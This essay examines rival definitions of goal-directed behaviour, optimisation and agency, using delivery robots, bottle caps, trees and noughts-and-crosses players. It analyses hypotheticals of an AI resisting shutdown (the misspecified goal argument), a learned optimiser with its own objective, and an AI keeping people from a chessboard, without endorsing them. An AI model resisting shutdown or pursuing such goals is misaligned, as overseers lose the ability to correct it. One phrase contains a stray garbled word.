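# Telling goal-directed behaviour from optimisation, and judging analogies for agency

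## Goals, search and agency: the terms and why they were separated

People call a system goal-directed when they can predict its behaviour well, in new situations as well as familiar ones, by supposing that it pursues some goal. A woman walking to the station is goal-directed in this sense, because anyone who knows where she is going can guess what she will do when she finds the bridge closed. Optimisation, a more technical notion, is roughly finding or bringing about something that ranks high by some standard. Agency is the capacity to act, and philosophers trace their discussion of it back to Aristotle. Writers on artificial intelligence often conflate these ideas, partly because the familiar examples, such as a human planner or a chess program, seem to show all three.

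### A delivery robot

Suppose a robot carries parcels from a depot to a block of flats. Its *policy* is the rule that determines what it does in each situation, or how likely it is to do each thing. For example, it might roll forward when the pavement is clear, stop at a red light, and at a locked door ring the bell nine times in ten and otherwise turn back. Any robot that acts has a policy. The policy may be just a *lookup table*, a stored list that gives a fixed response to each possible input without any calculation.

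A *preference ordering* ranks outcomes from worse to better. For the robot's owner, a lost parcel is worst, a late one is better and an on-time one is best. A *utility function* also shows how much better each outcome is than another by giving each a number, say 0 for lost, 6 for late and 10 for on time. Risky options can then be compared by their *expected utility*, which is the sum of each possible outcome's utility multiplied by its probability.

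Suppose the route through the park gets the parcel there on time in 70% of trips, gets it there late in 10%, and loses it in 20%. The road is slower but never loses the parcel, which arrives on time in 20% of trips and late in 80%.

- Park: 0.7 × 10 + 0.1 × 6 + 0.2 × 0 = 7.6
- Road: 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 6 = 6.8

A robot that maximises expected utility takes the park. Suppose the owner now minds lateness less, so the utility of being late rises from 6 to 8. The expected utility is then 7.8 for the park and 8.4 for the road, so the robot should take the road, although the ranking of the three outcomes has not changed.

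The robot might contain a program that lists the routes, works out these figures and picks the route with the highest. This is *internal search*. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) reserves the word "optimizer" for systems that search through possible outputs, plans or policies for ones that score high on an objective represented explicitly inside the system. Alternatively, an engineer could do the calculation once herself and install a single instruction to take the park route. On an ordinary day the two robots make the same trip, but the second contains neither the search nor the utility function. A robot can therefore act as an expected-utility maximiser would without searching internally.

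### The argument that raised the question

In *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior*, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah (2018) described what he called the misspecified goal argument. According to this argument, very intelligent AI systems will be able to make long-term plans to achieve their goals, and if those goals are even slightly wrong, the systems will become adversaries of the people who built them.

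Suppose the robot's owners define its goal as the number of parcels delivered on time and forget to specify anything else. A weak robot with this goal might only get in people's way on the pavement. A far more capable one that plans months ahead has a reason to stop anybody from switching it off, because it can't deliver parcels while it is off. Nobody has seen the robot resist. The prediction comes entirely from assuming that it has this goal and working out what would serve it, so the prediction is only as reliable as that assumption.

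Shah agreed with the argument if an AI is assumed to have goals, but he questioned that opening assumption because he could find no clear account of which behaviour is goal-directed. He proposed to characterise goal-directed behaviour by prediction in new situations, but admitted that he did not know how to say, in theory, which goals should count. In 2025, *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* still listed "What exactly is a goal?" among the questions that a researcher must answer before detecting one.

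When a reader asked whom he was arguing against, Shah replied that he had looked briefly for a good citation for the argument and had not found one, though many people he talked to seemed to hold the view. He explained why in a follow-up, *AI safety without goal-directed behavior*. The writers on AI risk he had read as a newcomer assumed that a superintelligent AI would maximise some utility function over the long-term future, and they mostly drew inferences from this assumption without stating it. He thought such an AI would probably be goal-directed by default, for reasons of economic efficiency. But he denied that this was logically necessary, since a programmer can write an algorithm that selects actions without searching over them and rating their consequences. If he is right, designers can choose whether to make an AI goal-directed, and they need terms to distinguish the options.

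Shah decided against the obvious term, "optimisation", because he thought people who use it typically assume they know the agent's preference ordering. He did not want to assume that, or even that the agent has a preference ordering.

These are two separate refusals. Measuring how well the robot optimises punctuality requires taking punctuality as the standard, and a stranger who comes across the robot in the street has no such standard. The second refusal is more radical. Suppose that the robot chooses the park over the road, the road over the canal path, and the canal path over the park. No strict ranking of the three routes fits those choices. Yet the parcel arrives each time, and an observer who supposes that the robot is trying to deliver it will correctly predict that it arrives. An ordering could still fit the choices if the robot were indifferent between the routes, but the observer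 doesn't have to settle whether it is before making the prediction.

### Three ways of predicting a system

The idea that one may treat a thing as having goals because this helps to predict its behaviour predates the debate about AI risk. In *Intentional Systems*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1971) distinguished three stances a person can take towards a system, using a chess-playing computer to explain them.

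Someone taking the *physical stance* predicts what a thing will do from its actual physical state and the laws of nature. In principle this would work for the chess computer, by tracing the effects of each input through the machine until it prints a move. In practice there are far too many variables, and people use the physical stance mostly for breakdowns, such as when the computer is not plugged in.

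In the *design stance*, we predict what a system will do from what its parts are for, regardless of what they are made of. For example, we can predict that a typewriter's bell will ring as the carriage nears the margin. Someone who knows the chess program can work out its reply by following its instructions. Such predictions fail when something malfunctions.

The *intentional stance* matters most here. The predictor assumes that the system has certain goals and information, then works out the most rational action given both. Dennett thought that by 1971 the best chess computers were too complex for even their designers to predict from the design stance, so a human opponent's best way to predict their moves was to work out what the best move would be. The method assumes that the system is optimally designed and working properly, so it can fail when the design is poor, even if nothing has broken.

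We can predict from the physical stance that the delivery robot will stop when its battery is flat, from the design stance that it will beep when it reverses, and from the intentional stance that it will try a neighbour's bell when nobody answers. Predictions from the intentional stance depend on an agent's information as much as on its goal. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, gives the example of a pizza delivery drone whose map mislabels a highway as the destination. The drone sets the pizza down in traffic, which nobody would predict from its goal alone.

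Dennett did not hold that an intentional system must really have beliefs and desires. He wrote that one may call them belief-analogues or "Intentional whatnots" without changing the predictions. His definition also does not require internal search. The choice of stance is pragmatic, and one person can use all three without contradiction, treating the chess computer as a rational opponent during the game, as a design when rewriting the program and as a physical object when repairing it. Levine finds the intentional stance increasingly useful for current AI agents, which browse the web and write and run code. When one books the wrong flight, even its operator asks what it was trying to do. Levine thinks the old objection that software has no goals of its own is correct for calculators and compilers.

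### Selection and control

The term "optimisation" also needs dividing. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, had measured the power of an optimising process by how small a target it hits within a space of possibilities. In *Selection vs Control* (2019), Abram Demski pointed out that "space of possibilities" covers two different situations.

In *selection*, a process can produce many options, score each one and keep the best. Demski's example is simulated annealing, which repeatedly constructs a candidate solution and gets feedback on how good it is, then outputs one. Trying one candidate does not change how good another is, and only the final output matters. In *control*, a process gets one attempt, which it makes as events unfold. A heat-seeking missile adjusts its course using sensor readings, but it flies only one path, and each adjustment changes what it can do later.

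The delivery robot may do both. It is selecting while it compares a thousand routes on its map, and controlling once it sets off, when it gets only one trip. An observer can assess the selection by comparing the chosen route with one drawn at random from the same thousand. To assess the control, the observer has to decide what else might have happened and what an unoptimised trip would look like, because the alternative trips never took place. The observer may also have to infer the utility function, since a controller need not represent one.

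Chess programs combine selection and control, which Demski regarded as the best known way to build a powerful controller. The program has to play one game well, which is control, and it picks each move by searching through many possible games, which is selection. A robot that plans on a map also combines them. The map limits how good its search can be, but its owner judges it by what it does in the street. Hubinger and colleagues' definition covers only selection. Demski, who wrote partly in reply to them, suspected that things become "agent-like" at some point before they contain a search.

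He did not manage to draw a sharp line between selection and control, and said so. Perfect feedback does not set selection apart, because a thermostat with a perfect reading of the temperature is still a controller. Nor does being free to perform badly until the process finishes, because natural selection is plainly selection even though it runs live. By the end he was considering whether the two terms describe kinds of analysis rather than kinds of object. Alex Flint's later term, *optimising system*, does not follow this distinction. It applies to any whole physical system that tends towards a small set of target states from many starting points, despite disturbances.

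### What "agency" adds

In a very broad sense, anything that has effects is an agent, including acid that corrodes metal. Philosophers usually mean something much narrower. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency*, the standard conception is that an agent is something that can act intentionally, and that unintentional actions derive from intentional ones. For example, if you turn on the light and alert a burglar without meaning to, alerting him counts as your action only because you meant to turn on the light.

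The standard theory adds a causal condition. A movement is an intentional action when mental states that make sense of it from the agent's point of view, such as desires, beliefs and intentions, cause it in the right way. TheYAML-free phrase "in the right way" excludes cases like that of a climber who intends to loosen his grip to rid himself of a man hanging from his rope. The intention unnerves him so much that his hand goes slack, so he has not acted even though his intention caused the movement.

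All this requires more than goal-directedness does. A person can predict the delivery robot's behaviour by supposing it has a goal, without believing that any mental state moves its wheels. Whether the robot has agency on the standard theory depends on what it takes to have mental states. If successful prediction is enough, as Dennett's approach suggests, there is no obvious obstacle to the robot having agency. Most defenders of the theory require real internal states that represent things, and then, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy puts it, the matter is "far from obvious". Pacherie (2026), in *Agency*, notes that taking human intentional action as the starting point makes it difficult to give a positive account of simpler forms of agency.

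In *Defining Agency* (2009), Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde started with simple cases and required an agent to meet three conditions together.

*Individuality* means that the system itself marks off what belongs to it. A cell does this by building and repairing its membrane. A gas in a container does not, because the container imposes the boundary.

*Interactional asymmetry* means that the system is an active source of its interaction with its surroundings. Energy use is a poor test of this, since a gliding bird is active but uses very little. Physical movement is also a poor test, since a diver's fall is much like that of someone who slipped off the cliff, but the diver changed the conditions of the interaction by jumping. Formally, system and environment influence each other under a set of conditions, and the agent changes some of these, *p*, during a period *T*, in a way that depends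 on its own state *S*: Δp = H_T(S). A kitten being warmed by its mother does not meet this requirement, because the mother is driving the interaction.

*Normativity* means that the interaction can succeed or fail by a standard that comes from the system. The tremors of a person with Parkinson's disease originate in that person, but no such standard applies to them. A bacterium swimming towards food meets all three conditions. Its actions can go well or badly for it because its continued existence depends on them.

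These authors use "norm" and "goal" interchangeably, so for them goal-directedness is one ingredient of agency, provided the goal is the system's own. The delivery robot does poorly on that requirement. They remark that people call robots agents because a robot's parts hold together and it meets performance criteria that an observer or designer finds useful. They did not restrict agency to living things, but they thought artificial agents still had a long way to go.

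Other writers do not distinguish agency from goal-directedness. Richard Ngo (2020), in *AGI safety from first principles*, uses the term "goal-directed agency" and gives a single list of abilities for both, including self-awareness, planning and flexibility. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) places goal-directedness "at the core of agency", while *Defining AI Agents* (2026) treats goal-directed behaviour as one dimension of an AI agent. The choice of definition can change whether something counts as an agent. Barandiaran and colleagues treat a bacterium as a clear case of an agent, but it would score close to zero on Ngo's list, where planning means considering a wide range of possible courses of action, including long ones.

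## Separating the senses of optimisation with simple physical cases

Like "agency", "optimisation" has rival definitions, and they differ even on whether some ordinary objects optimise. Some writers judge optimisation by how unlikely such a good result was. Hubinger and colleagues look for a search inside the system. Alex Flint looks at whether a whole physical system keeps heading for the same few states when disturbed. Bottle caps, rolling balls and trees are useful test cases because everyone agrees about what they do, so people who disagree about whether they optimise must mean different things by the word.

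### Improbably good outcomes

Yudkowsky's measure, which he set out in *Measuring Optimization Power* (Yudkowsky, 2008), needs a ranking of outcomes, taken from the preferences of whatever is doing the optimising, and a count of the outcomes that were possible. An observer counts the outcomes at least as good as the one that happened and compares them with the total:

bits of optimisation = log₂(possible outcomes ÷ outcomes at least as good as the actual one)

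Suppose the delivery robot could have taken 1,024 routes and took the single best one. Only 1 outcome in 1,024 is at least as good, which is 10 bits of optimisation. If three other routes were equally good, the fraction would be 4 in 1,024, or 8 bits. Each extra bit halves this fraction. In an example from *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, achieving the second-best outcome out of eight scores 2 bits. When outcomes aren't equally likely, the fraction becomes the probability of doing at least as well without any optimisation.

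The number of bits is a poor guide to how hard a task is. One commenter compared two tasks that each require ten million binary digits. In the first, the digits must all be the same, so only two outputs qualify (all zeros and all ones) and success scores 9,999,999 bits. Success scores fewer bits in the second, where the digits must play as a pleasant song, because far more outputs qualify. Yet a few lines of code can print ten million zeros, while composing a song takes much more code. Yudkowsky replied that printing zeros looks easy only because people immediately think of the short program. Someone who tried outputs at random, and learned only whether each one passed, would take longer to find the zeros than a song.

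The goal also limits how high the score can go. Suppose an AI's only aim is to stop a certain coin from landing heads on its next flip. Another commenter pointed out that the AI can score only about one bit, even if it vaporises the coin and uses the resources of a whole solar system to check that the coin is gone.

A good result does not always suggest that an optimiser produced it. If we knew that any optimiser in the area would achieve at least 100 bits, a 10-bit result would be evidence that no optimiser was present, even though chance would do as well only once in 1,024 tries.

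Another difficulty is that an observer can choose the ranking after seeing the outcome. Thirty coin flips always produce some sequence, and an observer could claim that a mind wanted exactly that one. Yudkowsky's answer was that positing a mind is justified only if stating what it wants and how powerful it is shortens the total description of what the observer sees, and if no better description leaves goals out. A coin that always lands heads can be fully described by saying so, without adding that it wants to land heads.

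### Comparing a system with its absence

Under a related test, which doesn't require counting outcomes, a system optimises for something if there is much more of that thing than there would be without the system, or with the system's parts arranged randomly. The AI researcher Daniel Filan thought this test was wrong, and gave the example of a bottle cap, which he owed largely to Demski. The water in a bottle would evaporate or spill without the cap, so the cap passes the test for keeping water in the bottle. But it is only a rigid object that somebody designed for that purpose.

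A defender of Yudkowsky can reply that the cap fails his extra condition, because "a rigid object of a certain shape" is a simpler description than "a thing that optimises for water in the bottle" and predicts the cap's behaviour just as well. Filan accepted that this excludes the cap but was uneasy about the method, because he thought a program that optimises badly, in ways that are easy to predict from its source code, should still count as an optimiser.

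Filan therefore added the example of his own liver, which has no such simple description. Without it he would die and earn nothing, so his bank balance would be much lower. Given how the rest of his body works, it is hard to think of anything the liver could do that would leave him richer. The absence test therefore implies that the liver optimises his bank balance, which is absurd. He later clarified that he was happy to call a liver an optimiser of something, since it reliably performs various tasks and helps to keep the body stable, but not an optimiser of his income.

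One reader defended the test by saying that the cap and the liver are "downstream" of real optimisers, a designer and natural selection. Filan replied that by the same reasoning natural selection would be downstream of an optimiser of the number of Holiday Inns, since there would be no Holiday Inns without natural selection. Another suggestion was to require that an optimiser sense the thing it optimises and have at least two ways of affecting it. This rules out both cases, because a cap senses nothing and a liver responds to blood, not to its owner's bank balance. But it is a requirement about how the system works, whereas the original test compared outcomes.

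The test also misses real optimisers. In *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*, Filan borrowed a device from the philosophy of moral responsibility. In a Frankfurt case, Alice decides to shoot Bob and does so, unaware that a chip in her brain would have forced her to shoot if she had decided not to. She seems responsible, although she could not have done otherwise. In Filan's version, a competent Go player imagines what would follow from various moves and plays the ones that make him more likely to win. He doesn't know that the Go master Shin Jinseo is standing behind him, ready to take over if the player starts to play very badly, dies or vanishes.

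Suppose the player wins 70% of such games and Shin would win 99%. The player is plainly trying to win and is good at it, but removing him raises his side's chance of winning by 29 percentage points, so by the absence test he is optimising to lose.

A reader objected that if the player cared only about his side winning, it would be a mistake not to let Shin play, so perhaps his goal is to win by himself or to have fun, and he pursues that goal well. This reply is weak as it stands, because if the player doesn't know Shin is there, we can't infer his goals from his failure to step aside. The same reader conceded the difficulty and illustrated it with a woman who spends her life pressing a button. People have given her overwhelming evidence that the button creates beautiful paintings, but it actually destroys them. Anyone who inferred her goal from the results would conclude that she wants fewer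 paintings.

We can find out what difference a system makes by comparing what happens with it and without it. That difference depends partly on what would replace the system, which may have nothing to do with what the system is doing.

### Search inside the system

Hubinger and colleagues require an optimiser to search internally with an explicit objective, which gives the intended answer in all three cases. The Go player qualifies, no matter who is standing behind him, but the bottle cap and the liver do not. The bottle cap is their own example of something that optimisation produced but that does not itself optimise. The designer did the search, looking through possible tools for one that would hold water in a bottle.

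The same distinction applies to machine learning. A training algorithm is an optimiser because it searches through possible settings of a neural network and keeps improving them by some measure. The trained network usually isn't an optimiser. A network that labels photographs, for example, doesn't generally compare possible labels against a goal. But training could also produce a network that predicts the results of several plans and picks the best. There would then be two optimisers, possibly with different objectives. Hubinger and colleagues compare this to evolution. Most organisms, including plants, only follow rules of thumb that evolution selected. Human brains also search, and people use that ability for their own ends, such as when they decide not to have children.

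Interviewed by Filan on the podcast AXRP (2021), Hubinger called this way of defining optimisation "very mechanistic", after mentioning Dennett's intentional stance and Flint's proposal as alternatives. Its advantage is that the verdict does not depend on a choice of baseline. The disadvantage is that somebody has to find the search and the objective, and some procedures that look like optimisation lack an explicit objective. Suppose a computer repeats this one instruction:

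y ← y × (1.5 − x × y² ÷ 2)

If y starts reasonably close to 1/√x, it gets closer with each repetition. This is Newton's method, a standard way of solving equations by successive improvement, but the instruction contains no score for how good y is. A reader of the 2019 paper doubted that even humans would qualify as optimisers, since presumably no part of the brain stores an objective function that the rest maximises. If that is right, the definition excludes what Hubinger and colleagues regard as a clear example. They were worried about systems that push the world in one consistent direction. They assumed that search would be enough to produce this behaviour, but said in a footnote that it was unclear whether search was either necessary or sufficient.

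### Systems that return to their course

*The ground of optimization* (Flint, 2020) defines an optimising system as a physical system that tends to move from any state in a large set, the *basin of attraction*, to a state in a smaller set, the *target set*, and still does so after disturbances. The system includes both whatever does the work and whatever it works on, and Flint does not ask which object is doing the optimising. One example is a sealed building site with builders, food, materials and a blueprint. Its target set consists of the arrangements that contain a house matching the blueprint. If somebody removes a wall at night, the builders put it back the next day.

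"Smaller" here is similar to Yudkowsky's small target. The main difference is that Yudkowsky asks how improbable the final state was, while Flint asks whether the system would still reach it if something interfered.

Flint's own worked example is a program that finds the square root of two by minimising (x² − 2)², which is zero when x² = 2 and positive otherwise. The program starts with an estimate, calculates the slope of this function there, and moves the estimate a little way downhill. The slope is 4x(x² − 2), so with a step size of 0.05 the rule is:

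new x = x − 0.05 × 4x(x² − 2)

Starting from 1.0, the slope is −4, so the estimate rises by 0.2 to 1.2. There the slope is −2.688, and the next estimate is about 1.334. (Flint's program uses a step size of 0.001, which reaches the same answer more slowly.)

Now suppose somebody overwrites the estimate in the computer's memory with 1.9. The slope there is 12.236, so the next step lowers the estimate by 0.612 to 1.288. The following estimates are 1.376, 1.405 and 1.412, approaching √2, which is about 1.414. The program recovers without any instruction for dealing with interference, because each step uses the slope at the current estimate, and here those steps lead back towards √2. Most software doesn't recover like this. Overwriting a variable that a web server is using will probably crash it or produce a wrong answer.

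The basin has limits, however. If the intruder writes 3 instead of 1.9, the next estimate is −1.2, and the program settles on −1.414, which minimises the function equally well but isn't the intended answer. If he writes 4, the estimates go to −7.2, then to about 65, and never settle. At 0 the slope is zero, so the estimate doesn't change. Flint described the basin as every number the computer can represent, which is too broad even with his smaller steps, because a negative estimate still leads to the negative root.

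This program is also a borderline case for the search definition. Flint's code includes a line that calculates (x² − 2)², but no other line uses the result. If someone deleted that line, the program would still find the root using the slope alone.

### From a rolling ball to a tree

A ball in a valley is about the simplest optimising system. It will roll to the bottom from anywhere on the slopes, even if you push it sideways on the way down. It doesn't search or store an objective, and it is robust to only a few kinds of change. A wall across the slope would stop it, for instance, and it wouldn't roll at all if you turned it into a cube.

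Now suppose a robot has the job of getting the ball to the bottom. If someone builds a wall, the robot lifts the ball over it. Flint calls this greater *robustness*, meaning the system can withstand more kinds of disturbance, or larger ones. He therefore treats optimisation as a matter of degree, with the ball alone a weak case and the ball with a robot a stronger one.

The robot also brings new weaknesses. Changing a single bit in its memory might stop it from working, whereas hardly any microscopic change would stop a ball from rolling downhill. A different small change, such as reversing a sign in its code, might make the robot carry the ball to the highest point instead, leaving the system just as robust but with a different target. Flint calls this *retargetability* and suggests that it may have something to do with what people mean by an agent. A microscopic change to a plain rolling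 ball can't redirect it to another destination.

His remaining measure, *duality*, is the extent to which an observer can separate the part that does the optimising from the part it works on. This is easy with the robot and the ball but much harder with a tree. Flint imagines a tree in a sealed region 100 metres across, with soil and air. Whether the tree starts as a seed or a sapling, the contents of the region tend towards one of the many arrangements that include a full-grown tree. Cutting off branches changes the eventual shape but not the tendency, and some trees grow a new trunk if cut down at the base. Flint thought no machine of the time could recover from comparable damage.

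Flint concluded that a tree doesn't divide into an optimiser and a thing optimised. Natural selection explains how seeds that grow into trees came to exist, but it doesn't make a particular tree grow. DNA may seem a better candidate for the optimiser because it stays the same while the tree grows, but it can do nothing without the rest of the cell, which depends on leaves and roots for energy and water. A tree is also only moderately retargetable, because giving it leaves of a new shape would mean changing the genes in all its cells at once.

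Flint deals with the liver in the same way. A person trying to get rich, together with the surrounding economy, is an optimising system, because the person can overcome many obstacles. The liver is necessary for this, but Flint thinks it is a mistake to ask whether it is *the* part doing the optimising, just as it would be a mistake to ask whether the planet or the star is doing the orbiting. This avoids the absurd conclusion, but a definition that applies only to the whole system may not help somebody who wants to know whether one component of a machine is dangerous. The same limitation affects the Go example, which Filan thought Flint's definition handled well. Shin's presence does make a win for the player's side more robust, but the system that tends towards a win is the room containing both men, and the definition doesn't separate their contributions.

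Flint also gives examples of systems that do not optimise. When billiard balls are bouncing around a table, moving one slightly will usually make them all come to rest somewhere different, so there is no small set of arrangements that they reach regardless of such changes. A satellite's motion is less chaotic, but a small push still puts it into a slightly different orbit, and nothing tends to bring it back. A capped bottle of water does not optimise either, because the water starts inside and merely stays there. If a molecule gets out, the cap does nothing to bring it back in.

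### Who chooses the states?

Readers of *The ground of optimization* soon noticed that several of these verdicts depend on how the observer describes the system. One reader suggested "a scorched pile of junk on the surface of the Earth" as the satellite's target. Thin air and the pressure of sunlight gradually slow many satellites, so unless something throws the satellite out of orbit, it moves toward that target much as a ball rolls toward the bottom of a valley. A satellite with thrusters that correct its course also returns to its original orbit after a push, if the observer counts the thrusters as part of the system. Flint himself was inconsistent about the satellite, since later in the essay he gives a satellite in orbit as an example of a system that settles into a loop of target states.

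The capped bottle raises the problem of relative size. Flint took the basin to be all the arrangements with the water inside the bottle, which made it identical to the target set and so excluded the bottle by definition. The same reader proposed counting every arrangement of the water in a sealed room. With an ordinary cap, the bottle still fails because water outside has no tendency to get in. But with a special cap that lets molecules in but not out, all the water would eventually collect in the bottle, and the system would pass. This approach seems better because the result depends on what the cap does.

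Flint's definition of an optimising system doesn't cover goals of keeping things as they are. One reader imagined a highly capable AI that tries to keep a chess set in one position for as long as possible and loses interest once anybody disturbs it. The AI can succeed only from states that are already target states, so it isn't an optimising system, however cleverly it keeps people away from the board. Other goals have no target states at all. Somebody who wants to travel as fast as possible will always prefer to go faster, and Flint noticed that the same is true of wanting a larger bank balance. Several readers suggested replacing the target set with a utility function, which can rank states without dividing them into successes and failures.

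"Smaller" is also hard to define mathematically. *Motivations for the Definition of an Optimisation Space* uses the example of a square-root algorithm that can start from any positive number and ends up close to the root. There are as many real numbers between 1.41 and 1.42 as there are positive real numbers, so the target is not smaller by count. Comparing lengths on the number line would make it smaller, but that choice of measure needs a justification, and most physical systems have no obvious equivalent of length.

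Even when counting works, an observer can inflate the result. Suppose a system has eight states and always moves to the same one. The ratio of starting states to target states is 8, which gives a score of 3 bits. Now add ten unrelated switches that reset to zero at every step. There are now 8 × 1,024 = 8,192 starting states and still one final state, so the score rises to 13 bits, although the system has become no more capable in any interesting sense. The reader who raised this objection considered requiring the simplest adequate description of the states, but expected that observers with different ideas of simplicity would still disagree.

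These objections matter most when someone uses the definition to compare the strength of two systems, or to deny that a particular system optimises. They matter less in the builders example, because we can see, without an odd choice of states, that the builders will replace the wall.

### Metal bars and rising entropy

If you heat one end of a metal bar and leave it alone, the heat spreads until the whole bar is at the same temperature. This happens from almost any starting pattern of temperatures, and if you warm one spot while the heat is spreading, the bar still evens out. A reader pointed out that this seems to satisfy Flint's definition of optimisation. The bar is more robust than an AI in one respect, since removing a speck of metal won't stop the heat from spreading, while removing a speck of a computer might stop the AI.

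Flint's comments on the universe suggest an answer. Flint denied that the universe is optimising for disorder, or allowed at most that it is an extremely weak case, even though an isolated system tends towards disorder, or higher *entropy*, under the second law of thermodynamics. Nearly all the possible arrangements of the universe's matter are already close to the disordered state, so the target set contains almost the whole basin. Similarly, nearly all the ways of sharing heat among the atoms of a bar give an even temperature.

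This answer relies on counting microscopic arrangements. The reader with the metal bar preferred to count states that people can tell apart, because these are what we care about. An even temperature is then one pattern among a vast number, and both the bar and the universe are powerful optimisers. But Flint's way of counting casts doubt on whether the tree is an optimiser. Another reader described a closed box of soil, air and fungal spores. As a mushroom grows, total entropy rises, so the box has more possible microscopic arrangements with the mushroom grown than it had at the start. The target set is then larger than the set of starting states, so growing a mushroom doesn't count as optimisation.

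Flint had anticipated part of this, noting that any sealed system eventually runs down, so strictly none of his examples keeps reaching its target for ever. He did not think this serious, since people describe thermostats without mentioning that the house will one day decay into gas. He suggested either assuming that each system has an outside source of power or saying only that it tends towards its target up to some time *T*.

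A time limit doesn't help with the mushroom, where entropy rises from the beginning. The outside source of power is more promising, and another reader completed the idea by adding that entropy also needs somewhere to go. A system can then concentrate itself into a small set of states by making its surroundings more disordered, and it must get rid of at least *X* bits of entropy to achieve *X* bits of optimisation. *algorithmic thermodynamics and three types of optimization* likewise treats optimisation as a local fall in entropy that cannot extend to everything. Yudkowsky made the same point in 2008 with a switch that decides whether the world survives. Forcing the switch to the right setting, when nobody knows how it is set, releases one bit of entropy, perhaps as a single photon of waste heat that we don't care about.

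### Solving in one step

Another objection to Flint's definition is that it requires a process in time. A program could minimise (x² − 2)² by algebra, setting the slope 4x(x² − 2) to zero, solving for x, and printing the positive root. It would have no running estimate to overwrite, and nothing would correct the answer if somebody changed it afterwards. Yet such a program seems to optimise, and more directly than one that moves downhill in small steps.

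Flint called the case fascinating but asked why needing time should count against a definition. Another reader replied that the computer still passes through a series of physical states while it does the algebra. But so does a computer running any program, including ones nobody would call optimisers, and Flint's criterion is whether the series would recover from a disturbance.

The definitions classify the algebraic program differently. It hits a tiny target in a large space, so it scores well on Yudkowsky's measure, provided that describing it by its goal is worthwhile. It doesn't generate and compare many candidates, so it is a doubtful case at best under Hubinger and colleagues' definition. It also doesn't return to the answer after interference. Calling this program an optimiser therefore describes the quality of its output, and gives no grounds yet for expecting it to overcome obstacles.

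### Optimising without being an agent

*Defining optimization*, from a group that studies the foundations of agency, reports that there is still no accepted formal definition of an optimising system. The group accepts that a ball rolling into a valley optimises, but finds such cases boring and is mostly interested in agents.

Flint also distinguished optimising systems from goal-directed agents. He wrote that a network that identifies faces is an AI system but not an optimising system, a tree is an optimising system but not a goal-directed agent, and a robot that moves a ball to a chosen place is both. A critical reviewer of his essay complained that he had not explained what distinguishes the robot from the tree. The reviewer thought that Flint's definition was essentially the established mathematical idea of an *attractor*, a set of states that a system approaches from nearby ones. The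 reviewer also thought that the phrase about disturbances added nothing, since a system that remains in its basin of attraction after a push will by definition continue to the target.

According to the reviewer, the ball lacks an agent's ability to learn, which lets the agent steer many different worlds towards an outcome without knowing beforehand which of them it is in. The ball reaches the bottom of its own valley, but if somebody puts it on the far side of the ridge, it will roll away from that valley just as reliably. A delivery robot that can learn its way around might find the right door in a town it has never visited. The reviewer warned that without this distinction, a list of "optimisation risks" would have to include pandemics and runaway global warming alongside AI, though each calls for a very different response.

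## Asking what the system would do in a new situation

In *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior*, Rohin Shah proposed calling a system goal-directed if we can predict what it will do in new circumstances by working out what would best achieve some goal. His account rests on the difference between, for example, a delivery robot that can find the right door in an unfamiliar town and one that can only follow a stored list of turns.

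The account applies regardless of how the system arrives at its behaviour or how improbable the result was. New circumstances matter because in familiar ones an observer can expect whatever happened last time, without thinking about goals. The argument about AI risk that Shah was examining depends on predicting what an AI would do in a new situation, the first time somebody tried to switch it off.

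### One board under two sets of rules

Shah compared two players of noughts and crosses. One is a program that uses the minimax algorithm, and the other is a lookup table with a stored move for every board. He gave no particular board, but this one will do, with X to move and the letters marking empty squares:

```
X | X | a
O | O | b
X | O | c
```

A minimax program plays out every possible continuation and scores each finished game, say +1 if X wins, 0 for a draw and −1 if X loses. It then works backwards to value the earlier positions. On X's turn, a position has the value of the best position X can move to. On O's turn, it has the value of the worst position for X that O can move to, because the method assumes that O plays well. Lecture slides from Pomona College describe this as searching down to the ends of the tree of possible games and "backing up" the values.

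On this board, X completes the top row by playing a, so a scores +1. If X plays b, blocking O's middle row, O replies at a and the game ends in a draw, so b scores 0. If X plays c, O completes the middle row at b, so c scores −1. The program plays a because it has the highest score.

The table plays just as well. Its maker could have filled it by running minimax once on every board and recording the answers. Nine squares with three possible contents each give at most 3⁹ = 19,683 boards, many of which can never occur. Nobody watching ordinary games could tell the two players apart.

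Now suppose that three in a row loses. The program recalculates. If X plays a, X loses at once. If X plays b, O plays c, and X has to complete the top row at a, so X loses then too. If X plays c, O can't play b without completing a row of its own, so O plays a, X plays b and the game is a draw.

| X's move | Three in a row wins | Three in a row loses |
|---|---|---|
| a | +1 | −1 |
| b | 0 | −1 |
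| c | −1 | 0 |

The program therefore plays c, which was its worst move under the old rules. The table still plays a and loses. Shah wrote that the minimax player looks as though it is trying to win and the table does not. He admitted that one could credit the table with the goal of following its list of moves, but thought such a strange goal perhaps shouldn't count.

### Is the comparison fair?

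In Shah's description, the program receives "the state and the rules of the game", while the table receives only the state, so only the program has the new rules. A human champion who didn't know the rules had changed would also take square a and lose, and her defeat wouldn't show that she had never been trying to win.

If we don't tell either player the new rules, the program keeps scoring games the old way. Both players take a, and both lose, so we learn nothing about the difference between them.

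If we give both the program and the table the current rule as input, the table needs an entry for each combination of board and rule, or up to 39,366 entries, and its maker has to work out the half for the reversed game. This larger table plays c, like the program. But the reversed game is no longer new to the table, so we should try another rule, such as one where the first player to hold three corners wins. The program then needs only a new way of scoring finished games, while the table needs thousands more entries that somebody has to calculate.

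The comparison is fair, then, if it is about what each player can do with a piece of information. The program can apply one new fact to every board, while the table can't use the fact until its maker has worked out the consequences. According to *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026), goals in general combine flexibly with new knowledge about the world. The paper mentions experiments in which researchers move the water in a maze and see whether a rat stops going to the old place after minimal training. The rat gets enough experience to discover the change but not enough to form a new habit, which is roughly like telling the program the rules.

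On Shah's account, a lookup table would have to count as goal-directed if its maker had foreseen every situation in which anyone might test it. This could really happen for noughts and crosses with a short list of rules.

Searching doesn't guarantee that a program is flexible, either. Chess has too many continuations to search to the end, so programs stop at a certain depth and estimate how good the position is for the player, as a course page from the University of Vermont explains. Suppose the estimate gives points for keeping pieces, and somebody changes the rules so that the player who gives checkmate loses, but doesn't change the estimate. The program will keep protecting its pieces as it would under the old rules, until the end of the game is close enough for its search to reach.

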